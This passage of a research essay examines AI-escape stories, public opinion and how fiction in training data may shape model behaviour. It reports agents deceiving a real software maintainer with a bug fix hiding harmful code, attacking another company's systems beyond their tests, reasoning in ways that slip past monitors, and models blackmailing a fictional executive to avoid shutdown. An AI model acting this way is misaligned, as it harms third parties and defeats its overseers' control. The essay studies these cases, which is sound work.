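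Six of the seven models in this part of the study frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause real harm. The result depends somewhat on the wording, since only three models showed clear evidence of a gap between what they said and what they did when the question was simply whether the maintainer was real. The one model that didn't attack was Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model. The researchers think this may be partly because its reasoning shows more awareness that it might be under evaluation. In the terms of the free test, its *q* has gone up, so they can learn correspondingly less from its good behaviour. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of these experiments because it recognised the simulation too often, though they tested it in a separate set of simulated challenges.

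Mythos 5 also behaved badly in Anthropic's separate experiments, but these make the problem look more particular to that model. When Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 started the attack 83 per cent of the time, while three other models did so between 0 and 13 per cent, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined why Mythos 5 so often stated that the maintainer was simulated. It argued, for example, that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers use these assistants too. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and they call this motivated reasoning. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of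 the runs that ended in an attack included any explicit thought about harming real people.

In the stories, motivated reasoning is usually the gatekeeper's weakness. Caleb has bad reasons for thinking Ava loves him, and they all support what he wants to believe. "Motivated" may be too human a word for Mythos 5's reasoning, but its mistakes all favoured continuing the task.

Reasoning of this kind also makes it harder to monitor a model by reading its thoughts, because the monitor reads the model's excuse along with the action. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed one of Anthropic's own incidents for this reason. Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the GitHub attack immediately, the Indian Express reports. In its post introducing the investigation, AISI (2026) takes the cautious view that a test environment has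 to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

### "Rogue" and "escape"

AISI says its case wasn't an escape. It had given the agents internet access, and none of them tried to break out of the sandbox, the sealed part of its systems where they ran. "Escape" fairly describes what happened at OpenAI, but it is doubtful whether the word applies to the tests that were accidentally connected to the internet.

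Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, objects to the motive that "rogue" implies. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American. She thinks the word hides the decisions of the people who built these agents to find weaknesses and then put them in flawed or permissive environments. She traces the behaviour to an old problem in machine learning, where a system finds an unintended shortcut to the goal it was set.

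John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Anadolu that the science-fiction scenario in which AI quickly becomes too capable to control has not happened. He also suspects companies like OpenAI of using such incidents as a "sales pitch" for how powerful their systems are. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who lectures at Harvard, finds that harder to believe now that similar behaviour has appeared in so many places. The suspicion also doesn't apply well to AISI, which has no model to sell. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies scheming by AI, adds that the laboratories have billions of dollars at stake in preventing this behaviour and still can't prevent it.

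Mitchell is right about the break-ins, since somebody had assigned these agents to break into things. Her account explains less of what happened to Demir. AISI didn't ask for a fake reviewer, and an employee who invented one to finish a job would be in serious trouble, even if he did it for his employer. The agents stuck to the goals they had been given but ignored limits that their operators had taken for granted. "Rogue" is a fair word for ignoring those limits, but many people will take it to mean that the agents had goals of their own.

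Schneier compares the agents to a genie that grants a wish in a way the wisher didn't want. That genie has no plans of its own, unlike the fisherman's jinni, which wanted above all to get out of the jar.

### Which parts of the plot were there

According to the published accounts, the agents went outside their tests to finish them. None is known to have wanted to escape. In staged tests, some models have blackmailed fictional employees to avoid being replaced, but self-preservation is not among the reasons given for the 2026 incidents. The talk of captivity or fear of being switched off came from LaMDA and ChatGPT, in conversations with men who were already wondering whether these systems were conscious.

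Those men also had no power to release anything. Only the staff running the tests did, and the agents never asked them. OpenAI's agents bypassed the staff, and AISI had allowed internet access beforehand. The maintainer of the project that SC Media identifies as myNetwork was a real gatekeeper who could refuse. But he was guarding his own software, and the agent was trying to get something into it. He also had no reason to suspect that he was talking to a machine, which every gatekeeper in the AI-box games knows from the start.

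No agent promised good behaviour in return for its freedom or offered to go away, so the commitment problem never came up.

The closest match is Vinge's prisoner, which gets out by giving "helpful advice". The agent offered a bug fix that worked but came with harmful code. Even a maintainer determined never to release an AI would have seen no reason to refuse it. The actual maintainer closed the request because he learned what the code did.

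## How the stories affect public opinion

People online have named 22 July 2026 "Skynet Day", after the computer in the *Terminator* films. The day before, OpenAI had announced that its agents had broken into another company. The name suggests that fiction shapes how the public sees AI. This could mean that people know about AI mainly from fiction, or that they borrow words and images from it to talk about real events. It could also mean that fiction changes what they believe or which policies they support, but that is a much stronger claim. Someone can call an accident "Skynet" as a joke even if the films haven't influenced their opinions.

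### Where people hear about AI

For *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2021), Kelley, Yang and colleagues surveyed 10,005 people in Australia, Brazil, Canada, France, India, Nigeria, South Korea and the United States in July 2019. Forty per cent said they had learned about AI from films or television shows. Slightly more named social media (45 per cent) and television reports (42 per cent), while only 13 per cent named their own experience with products that use AI. People could name several sources, so the survey doesn't show how much they learned from each.

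Kelley and colleagues also cite a survey by Blumberg in which 58 per cent of Americans said they got information about AI from films, television and social media. That figure is less useful, because it would include somebody who had only read posts about AI or watched the news. In a 2016 CBS survey they cite, about four in five people had seen at least one of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot* (19 per cent had seen none), though they may not have thought of the films as a source of information.

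All these figures are out of date because they predate ChatGPT, and many people have since talked to an AI themselves. Comparable figures for 2025 or 2026 are hard to find, since newer surveys tend to cover what people expect from AI, not where they heard about it. A new survey would very likely show that many more people had learned about AI by using it.

People rarely bring up fiction when they describe AI in their own words. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) reports a survey of 1,078 people in the United Kingdom, 622 of whom explained what they would tell a friend AI was. A quarter of the explanations mentioned robots, but only 14 people mentioned fiction. Six of them named Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, perhaps because the question had just used its title, and two named *The Terminator*. Others may have got the idea of robots from films and forgotten,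 so fiction had probably influenced more than 14 people.

### What "Skynet Day" leaves out

The evidence that people borrow words from fiction is much better. Laurie Kellman and Lindsey Bahr of the Associated Press wrote a story about the new name, which ran on ABC7 as *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (2026) and in other outlets. In the WTOP version (2026), they compare the breakout to the alien queen learning to use a lift in *Aliens* and the velociraptors opening a door in *Jurassic Park*. They also mention HAL reading the astronauts' lips in *2001* and list *The Matrix*, *Ex Machina* and *Minority Report* among other films about dangerous machines.

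The alien and the dinosaurs resemble OpenAI's agents more than Skynet does. Like the agents, they get past a barrier that people expected to hold, without asking anyone. Skynet already controls the weapons and attacks to save itself, whereas OpenAI's agents were trying to do well on a test.

Kellman and Bahr say that the Skynet of the films is not imminent. But a reader who pictures Skynet will still imagine a machine that made up its own mind, and Melanie Mitchell objects to the word "rogue" for the same reason. The article's first lines also make it harder to see who was responsible, because they say that "OpenAI broke out of its test corral", which describes the company as the one that escaped.

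The article also calls "What if it breaks out?" a Frankensteinian question, though nobody locks the Creature up in Shelley's novel. The only film it mentions in which an AI talks a human into letting it out is *Ex Machina*, which appears only as a title in a list. When journalists needed a story about an AI escape, they mostly chose ones without persuasion, which was accurate in this case.

The comparison changed as the story spread. Hürriyet Daily News' *A rogue AI agent sparks Skynet fears* is a shorter version that omits the explanation of how Skynet differs from the real event but keeps a line near the end saying that Skynet is still fiction. The headline of the Chinese-language World Journal's *人工智慧若武器化 電影魔鬼終結者「審判日」恐成真* means roughly that the films' "Judgment Day" could come true if AI becomes a weapon, but the article also reports details that have no parallel in *The Terminator*: in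 separate incidents, Anthropic's models had internet access because of a configuration error and mistook the hacking for part of the test. In Romania, HotNews.ro's *A venit „Ziua Skynet” și noi n-am băgat de seamă?* (2026) combined the film comparison with some computer scientists' and security specialists' suspicions about OpenAI's account.

People were using this vocabulary long before July. In 2016 Paul Selva, then the second most senior officer in the American military, spoke of "the Terminator conundrum", the problem that machines might be able to make life-or-death decisions before people had agreed on rules for them. When reporters described Lavender, an Israeli system that ranks people by how likely they are to be militants, a Reddit user wrote that Skynet had arrived with a pleasant name. The Israeli military says that its analysts check the targets independently. Skynet has no analysts,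 so the comparison leaves out the important questions about Lavender, which concern those analysts and their commanders, whether or not they check the targets well.

Asked why they couldn't influence the development of AI, one of the British respondents used an older image: "that shit's out of the bottle now". In "The Fisherman and the Jinni", the fisherman gets the jinni back into the jar, but the everyday expression about the genie being out of the bottle leaves that part out.

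### Does fiction change anyone's mind?

The best direct test concerns weapons that choose their own targets. In 2018, Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts, published an experiment with a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, which they describe on the political science site Good Authority. They asked people about these weapons and about which of a number of hit films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half of the sample got the film questions first, so that films would be on their minds when they gave their opinions.

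Thinking about films made no significant difference overall. Calling the weapons "killer robots" made no significant difference either, which matched what Carpenter had found in an earlier survey about a campaign to ban them. But she thinks the phrase affected how the media covered the campaign.

These results are weaker evidence against the influence of films than they seem. With about 500 people in each half, the margin of error on the difference is roughly six percentage points for a yes-or-no question, so Carpenter and Young could have missed a small effect. More importantly, they reminded people of films without showing them any. If most Americans had already seen *The Terminator* or something like it, the films could have affected both halves equally years earlier, and the comparison wouldn't show it.

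People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons. This doesn't show that the films caused their opposition, because people who already distrust machines may enjoy films about machines going wrong. But among the keenest viewers, those who got the film questions first were more opposed than the rest. Carpenter and Young assigned the question order at random, so this is better evidence of cause. However, the result comes from a small part of the sample, where chance differences are common, and it would need repeating.

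Surveys about AI in general have sometimes found the opposite: frequent viewers of science fiction were more willing to support developing AI. This is plausible, since even a frightening film can make a technology look exciting. Fiction was only one of many factors linked to people's views in a survey of Americans described in University of Delaware's *Artificial intelligence*. Almost half of the respondents used a voice assistant such as Siri, and 63 per cent of those users supported developing AI.

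Paul Scharre, who writes about military technology, asked in a book whether people would fear autonomous weapons if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films, as quoted by ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence institute. Carpenter and Young's respondents probably would have feared them anyway. They gave moral and tactical reasons, and only a few mentioned science fiction. But people are bad at identifying where their own fears come from. In a University of Delaware thesis, Obozintsev found that describing AI as a Pandora's box had almost no effect on people's opinions of it. Participants still wrote about threatening computers and killer robots, and Obozintsev concluded that such images were a foundation for how people understand AI. The images people already have may strongly affect their opinions, even if mentioning them once more has little effect.

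Stories have changed people's opinions in some experiments. *It's the End of the World and They Know It (2018)* reports three experiments in which dystopian fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. It didn't lower their trust in politics, though many people would have expected it to. Dystopian stories are often about rebellion against an unjust power. If a story about an imprisoned AI works the same way, it might make people readier to excuse the AI than to fear it, as many viewers excuse Ava in *Ex Machina*.

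That is a guess, because none of these experiments used a story in which an AI persuades someone to release it. They tested a label, a reminder, a way of describing AI, and dystopian fiction in general.

### Eight claims about AI

Cave and colleagues asked their British respondents about eight claims that are common in stories about AI. The respondents said whether they had heard each one in the media or in conversation, how they felt about it, and whether they thought it would come true. They rated their feelings on a ten-point scale, with 1 to 3 counting as concerned and 8 to 10 as excited.

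| Claim | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| AI lets us live for ever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| AI gives our military smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| We rely on machines too much and they replace people | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
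| Computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| We come to prefer AI's company to people's | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Our bodies become more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

None of the eight claims involves an AI persuading someone to release it. The closest is that computers will become more powerful than us, which 30 per cent of respondents thought likely and 16 per cent thought unlikely. That claim doesn't mention confinement or hostility, and a person could agree with it because computers can beat people at chess.

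Two other claims are closer to how Ava wins over Caleb. Only 20 per cent had heard that people might come to prefer AI's company, but 51 per cent were concerned about it, so at least 31 per cent were concerned about an idea they didn't recall hearing. Almost three times as many people were concerned about AI as a perfect friend as were excited about it, although the survey described this friend in entirely positive terms. Some may have forgotten hearing such stories, but it's also possible that people don't need a film to see what is wrong with a machine that meets their every desire.

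Cave and colleagues were surprised to find that only 39 per cent of people with less education and lower incomes had heard that computers might become more powerful than humans, compared with 47 per cent of the rest. One might have expected the reverse, since British tabloids often illustrate even harmless AI news with a picture of the Terminator, but people who see such pictures evidently don't always remember an argument about AI.

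In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 possible developments, one of which was that AI would consider humans a threat. Each person rated 15 of them. Overall, the public expected more risk and less benefit than the experts did. Films alone can't easily explain this gap, because the experts have presumably seen them too. Knowledge of AI, or a career in it, seems a more likely explanation.

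### Stories that governments hear

Fiction might affect policy even if it hardly changed public opinion, because a few officials write the rules. For *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter interviewed campaigners and observed their events to study how science fiction enters the debate on autonomous weapons. Such research can find influences that an opinion poll would miss, but it can't show what the campaign would have been like without science fiction.

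*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) uses "stories" more broadly, to mean the futures people describe when they argue about AI policy. It compares three texts. The first, from the institute Yudkowsky helped found, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warns of human extinction. The second is a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI to develop as fast as possible. The third comes from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which is concerned with harms AI is already doing, especially to marginalised people.

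Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three treat the future as settled unless people adopt the proposed remedy. In MIRI's text, humanity must stop superhuman AI with a global "off switch" or be destroyed. Anyone who accepts that choice will have little interest in measures in between, such as watching how systems behave in use and adjusting the rules. Oldenburg and Papyshev see a similar rigidity in actual policy, such as a 2023 American executive order that applied extra rules to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, as if the amount of computing determined the danger.

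They admit that they don't know how such ideas reach policymakers, and leave that to later research. A government might also choose a computing threshold simply because computing is easier to measure than danger. Their paper is therefore better evidence of what the three camps have in common than of any effect on governments. It doesn't analyse fiction either, though MIRI's choice between a shut box and the end of the world resembles the choice in these stories.

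### False alarm or early warning

Critics say these stories exaggerate AI's malice. Ed Finn, whom Carpenter and Young quote from the *New York Times*, thinks people worry too much about rogue machines. He calls this a dangerous way to think about AI because stories influence decisions. Connolly, in *How Hollywood Skews Our Understanding of AI*, objects to constantly showing robots as a threat to humanity. Cave and colleagues fear that people who imagine AI with a body will worry about robots with guns and overlook real problems such as biased algorithms.

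The stories can also make a serious risk sound childish. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev, Andreessen's manifesto associates people who urge caution with *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*. This works on any audience that knows the films and thinks them silly, even if no one has ever changed their mind about AI because of a film.

The emphasis on malice also gives people the wrong test for danger. OpenAI's agents got into another company's systems without hating anyone, and an agent could do much more damage in the same way. But someone who has learned that an AI breaks out when it becomes self-aware and hates us may see no sign of either in these agents and conclude that there was nothing to worry about.

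Defenders can answer that fiction got people to take containment seriously before there was any evidence. *Science fiction helps us deal with science fact*, an essay in The Conversation, makes a similar case for the genre in general. Kellman and Bahr open their article by saying that James Cameron did warn us, and they describe the July breakout as a told-you-so moment for researchers who had been warning about AI for years. Some of the public was worried early too. In a British Science Association survey reported in Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016), 36 per cent thought AI threatened humanity's long-term survival.

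These facts don't show that fiction is responsible. The British survey covered survival but not containment or the source of people's fear. Cameron may not have meant *The Terminator* as a warning, since Kellman and Bahr repeat the legend that it began with a fever dream after he ate something bad. Writers would have kept inventing escapes whether or not real AI was ever likely to escape, because escapes make good plots. A film like his therefore gave nobody a reason to expect a real escape, although it may have made the idea easier to take seriously once researchers offered real reasons.

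Worrying about AI also doesn't give people much say in how it develops. In the survey by Cave and colleagues, 62 per cent felt unable to influence this, and some of them said nobody had asked. Critics and defenders of the stories both assume that fiction strongly affects public opinion, but experiments so far give neither side much support. The critics do have good evidence that film comparisons can mislead people about particular events, and that opponents of regulation can use them for ridicule.

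### One door, one guard, one conversation

People use Skynet as a name for an AI disaster, but stories in which an AI persuades a gatekeeper to release it are more likely to affect how they think about preventing one. These stories encourage at least three intuitions, which people could easily hold without ever having been afraid of a robot.

The stories can give people the idea that an AI is either completely confined or completely free. People who think this way will want to know whether an AI is connected to the internet, and will feel safe if it isn't. They may not think to ask which files it can change, whose passwords it can read, or what happens to the code it writes. They may also give up too early, like the respondent who thought AI was already out of the bottle, since there seems to be little point in confining something that has already escaped. In practice, a company can take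 back some of an agent's permissions and leave others in place.

The plot also makes one person the AI's only guard, so safety depends on his character. A viewer of *Ex Machina* thinks about what Caleb should have noticed and whether a less lonely man would have done better. Thinking about real AI this way leads people to ask whether they trust the head of a company, when it may matter more whether anyone was watching the test at all. It also encourages them to look for one person to blame when something goes wrong. If there isn't one, they may blame the machine, which the phrase "rogue agent" makes easy to do.

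The last intuition is that a single conversation decides whether an AI gets out. In the stories, the gatekeeper knows when the AI is asking to be let out and can stop it by refusing. In reality, people often extend an AI's access a little at a time, for reasons unrelated to anything it said. The name "Skynet Day" wrongly suggests that the events had a decisive moment, as in the films, where Skynet becomes self-aware at 2.14 a.m. on a particular date. OpenAI's agents attacked over several days, and 22 July was only when much of the public was reading about it.

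It isn't known how many people hold these intuitions or whether they got them from stories, but researchers could find out. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI? (2026)* tests whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views, and its design would suit this question too. Participants answer questions about AI, read a packet of material, and then answer again. Some get a packet about the risks of AI, to check that one reading session can shift views. A similar experiment could give some people a story about an AI that persuades a guard to release it, others a story about an AI that escapes through careless permissions, and the rest a story about something else. Everyone would then divide an imaginary safety budget between choosing better guards, limiting what the AI can reach, and monitoring what it does. If people who read the guard story spent more on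 guards than the other groups did, the plot would have changed which safety measures they supported.

Researchers testing whether one of these stories changes people's opinions would have to question their participants again some weeks later, since most of the persuasive effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured had faded by the time of their follow-up. Even a study with that follow-up would cover only one story, and most people have absorbed dozens since childhood.

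*The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) suggests why such experiments are rare. Scientists are reluctant to study people's reactions to technologies that don't exist yet, because it is hard to know whether people would react the same way in real life. The paper recommends simulating the future technology as vividly as possible and measuring what people do as well as what they say. For this plot, that would mean having members of the public act as gatekeepers while an actual AI asks them to let it out.

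## How the stories affect the machines trained on them

The AI in such an experiment would probably already know the plot, since its training text is likely to include summaries of *Ex Machina* and long arguments about whether an AI could talk its way out of a box. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote on X that it believed the original source of its models' attempts to blackmail people in a staged test was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Euronews, 2026).

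### How a story could turn into behaviour

To continue a story well in pretraining, a model has to predict what each character will do next, so it learns how detectives, villains and robots usually behave. Post-training then gets it to play one character, a helpful assistant, in conversations with users.

Developers can't cover every situation in post-training. The hypothesis is that in situations they left out, a model acts the way pretraining taught it to expect an AI to act. If the AIs in its training text usually lie and scheme to stay switched on, the model would tend to do the same. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned AI is one that acts against its developers' intentions.

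On this account, a model may resist being switched off just because it has learned that AIs in that position resist, even if it isn't afraid. Its lack of fear would make little difference to a person it threatened.

### The blackmail tests

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes the best-known of these tests, which Anthropic ran in 2025. Claude Opus 4 monitored the email of a fictional company, Summit Bridge, and learned that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. In 96 per cent of runs, it threatened to reveal the affair if he went ahead.

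Anthropic tested 16 leading models in scenarios of this kind. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle as often as Claude did. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta each blackmailed him in 80 per cent of runs, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

These figures don't show how often a model would blackmail a real employee, because Anthropic gave the models a goal, a threat and a secret they could use. The company says it has never seen them do this in actual use. But the models in the tests reasoned their way to blackmail. Fortune (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that the models "calculated it as the optimal path". In one sample of a model's reasoning, an AI instructed to serve American interests argues that it can't serve them once Kyle has shut it down, so it should use the affair against him.

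Kyle is a kind of gatekeeper because he can decide what happens to the AI. Like HAL, it tries to stay switched on rather than asking to be let out. If Kyle gives in, he faces the usual commitment problem, because the AI could still use the affair against him later.

### What Anthropic found a year later

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for the blackmail. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have rewarded it by accident. The blackmail might have been a side effect of training for other skills. Or the safety training might have had a gap, which the model filled with what it had learned in pretraining.

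They think the gap was largely responsible. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all its safety training consisted of ordinary conversations in which the model used no tools. This had been enough for a chatbot but not for an agent in charge of a company's email. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites another study by Anthropic researchers, in which standard training made a model behave safely in chat but did not stop it from misbehaving in agentic tasks.

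The gap explains why the model didn't behave as Anthropic wanted, but not why it turned to blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it as such stories usually go. To test this, they changed the AI's name in a scenario where it has a chance to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, though it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude.

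The safety training therefore seems to have tied good behaviour partly to one character. This link is incomplete even in later models. Claude Opus 4.5 gives somewhat different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what "you" think.

Kutasov and colleagues then tried to change what the model predicts AIs in general will do. They trained a base model, which has been through pretraining only, on 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) of new fiction. A language model had written the stories, in which an AI acts in line with Claude's "constitution", the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. The stories weren't specifically about blackmail or the other test scenarios. After some ordinary chat training, the model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less in the tests than one that wasn't.

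A much larger collection, which combined documents about the constitution with stories of this kind, cut the blackmail rate from 65 per cent to 19. The documents included imitation blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, so the drop can't be credited to fiction alone. But adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories showed characters calmly handling difficult everyday conversations. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the calm mattered or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have worked.

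### Examples and reasons

Anthropic first tried a more direct remedy. The researchers collected about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resists a temptation very similar to the ones in the tests. Training on them reduced misbehaviour only from 22 per cent to 15 per cent.

They then generated new transcripts with an extra instruction to think carefully about matters such as honesty, rules and human oversight. They removed the instruction before training, so that only the answers remained. The AI in these transcripts also resisted temptation, but it was more likely to discuss why. Training on the best set reduced misbehaviour to about 3 per cent.

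Kutasov and colleagues admit they don't fully understand why their methods work. One likely reason is that a good action on its own fits many lessons. If an AI reads about an affair and then gets on with its work, the lesson could be that blackmail is wrong, or only that the affair had nothing to do with the task. A model that has learned the second lesson may still use the affair when it becomes useful. An explanation of why it is wrong to coerce people with their secrets rules out the second lesson and also applies to situations that look nothing like Kyle's inbox.

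The most efficient training set fits this explanation. Its examples show a human user facing the dilemma while the AI only gives advice. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the AI resisting temptation itself. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers left out the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent.

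The Next Web describes the remedy differently, as stories in which fictional AIs face the same kinds of threat and choose better. That is closer to the approach that Anthropic found risky. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios resembling the tests, and its blackmail rate fell nearly to zero, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5. Because it had practised on similar scenarios, a gatekeeper could infer much less from a pass about how it would behave elsewhere.

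The Next Web also reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail evaluation. Haiku 4.5 was trained on similar scenarios, so its score is weak evidence. The models after it weren't, so their scores are stronger evidence, but Anthropic's Mythos 5 later deceived a real software maintainer in the summer of 2026. Kutasov and colleagues had said in May that a zero on their tests didn't guarantee safety in every situation.

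### Changing what a model learns from the start

Anthropic's researchers trained models on their stories after pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues varied the pretraining text instead. They compared four small models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The first was trained on about 550 billion tokens of ordinary text, and the second on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents. One model's documents showed AIs behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well.

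They then gave each model thousands of questions in which an AI has to choose between a good action and a tempting bad one. One question puts the model in the position of Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, which can make its successor loyal to its developers or to itself. Some questions had matching synthetic documents, while others came from textbooks and had none. The last column of the table shows the results after post-training, when the researchers also told the model that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

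| Pretraining text | Bad choices, matched questions | Bad choices, unmatched questions | Matched questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad AIs added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Good AIs added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Adding documents about good AIs had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to questions without matching documents. Much of the effect remained after post-training, which narrowed the gap between this model and the ordinary one from 36 percentage points to 25.

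The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. They raised the rate only from 45 per cent to 51, and made no difference on the unmatched questions. Each question has two answers, so a model that chose at random would score 50 per cent, about the same as the model with the bad examples. After post-training, that model did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to correct.

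The timing seems to matter. Adding the bad examples only near the end of pretraining raised the rate to between 67 and 74 per cent, well above chance. After post-training it fell to about 43 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. So text about bad AIs can make a model worse, though these results don't show that the amount already on the internet does so in the same way.

These results come from small models that answered multiple-choice questions, and the researchers had the resources for only one training run per mixture. Their post-training was also simpler than what the leading companies use. But unlike Anthropic, they have published their models and data, so other people can check the work.

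### Is science fiction to blame?

Both studies found that adding text changes how a model behaves. The claim that existing science fiction caused the blackmail is an inference, because added text could improve a model's behavior even if earlier stories hadn't caused the bad behavior.

Tice and colleagues came closer to testing the cause by removing text about AI from the training data, after which the model made bad choices less often. But their filter took out most discussion of AI, including news and research as well as fiction with unfriendly characters like HAL. The model might have learned to make those choices from essays by people worried about AI rather than from stories.

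Adding fiction on its own did much less than adding the researchers' other documents. One collection consisted of old novels with an AI written in, such as *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. The researchers point out that most of a novel is about other characters and scenery, while their documents were about the same dilemmas as the questions. A small model may also be unable to apply a story about a raft on the Mississippi to a decision about its successor. Anthropic's stories worked better, perhaps because its models were more capable or because the stories described the AI's reasoning. If a text's effect depends on how much of it is about an AI's decisions, an essay on how an AI might deceive its developers could teach a model more than *The Terminator* does.

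Kutasov and colleagues wrote that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction, and the statement on X said "we believe". Ars Technica's headline, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), attributes this explanation to Anthropic, but The Next Web's headline could easily make readers think someone had traced the blackmail to particular stories.

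*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, a critical post on LessWrong, objects that the evidence falls short of the claim. ("Hyperstition" here means that writing about misaligned AI helps to bring it into existence.) In the comments, its writer offers two other explanations that fit the same results. The model may have learned from stories about people who blackmail each other, and cast itself as an employee about to lose his job. The scenario encourages this, since the first few emails reveal an affair that the model can use for blackmail. Or the later stages of training, which reward success at tasks, may have given the model a weak drive for power. In either case, training on many stories about good AIs could have overwhelmed the effect.

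One commenter defends Anthropic by arguing that the stories still had an effect after further training, so what a model learns in pretraining clearly matters. The post's writer agrees that pretraining matters, but doesn't think this points to text about evil AI in particular.

Kutasov and colleagues have an argument against blaming the later training, because their models' behaviour kept improving during it. But the training they used for this test was specifically meant to make models harmless, so the result gives little evidence about whether training in other skills, such as programming, might have encouraged a drive for power.

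Direct evidence also shows that stories without any AI in them can change an AI. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, someone insults a helpful person, who then slips harmful suggestions into friendly answers. Afterwards, the model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of ordinary conversations in which the user became rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. It still described itself as an AI while doing this. In preliminary tests, stories about AIs did not have significantly more influence than stories about humans.

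The same researchers found that a model more readily adopts the habits of characters who resemble it. When helpful characters had one odd habit and dismissive characters had another, the model showed the helpful characters' habit about 50 per cent of the time and the dismissive characters' about 10 per cent. Skynet would therefore be an unlikely source of Claude's behaviour, because it is nothing like a helpful assistant. HAL would be a likelier one, because he is polite and competent until he decides to kill the crew. The effect may be weaker in real pretraining, where stories are mixed with a great deal of other text. *Story Imprinting* also mentions 2023 research that looked for the training text behind a model's statement that it didn't want to be shut down. One of the most influential documents was about a human struggling to survive in a desert.

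*The Storyteller in the Model* (2026) warns that the influence of stories is hard to separate from that of alignment training and other kinds of writing. Nobody has yet separated these influences in the case of the blackmail.

### Who benefits from the explanation

Anthropic has an interest in this dispute. Futurism's *Blame Game* accuses the company of shifting the blame for Claude's behaviour onto humanity. The LessWrong post calls the theory convenient for an AI company, because it makes the people who warn about AI partly responsible for the danger. Its writer adds that Anthropic would still be at fault if the theory were true, since the company chose the training text and built the model.

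In its own study, Anthropic reports that its safety training had a gap, which better training largely closed. This account is less flattering to the company than its statement on X. Stories may have suggested blackmail to the model, but the company could have prevented the blackmail without changing what anyone had written. The gap is therefore the more useful explanation, even if the one about stories is also true.

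The results give novelists little reason to stop writing about dangerous machines. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding examples of AIs behaving well helped far more than removing most discussion of AI. The LessWrong post does favor leaving some fiction about psychotic AIs out of training data, but it argues that a very capable AI could discover without stories that staying switched on helps with almost any goal. The model that threatened Kyle for the sake of American interests produced roughly that argument. It may have picked up the idea from a story, or it could have worked it out from its instructions.

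### Stories of escape and persuasion

Neither study isolates stories in which an AI escapes or persuades someone to release it. Anthropic's stories showed AIs behaving well in general, and its tests covered blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes. Tice and colleagues asked about deception, power-seeking and resistance to shutdown, among other things, but combined the answers into a single score.

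The blackmail test comes closest to these stories, because the AI uses words to pressure a person who has power over it. But it makes a threat, as Colossus does, and doesn't try to win Kyle's sympathy or promise him anything. The result therefore doesn't indicate whether a model that has learned from *Ex Machina* would be more likely to behave like Ava.

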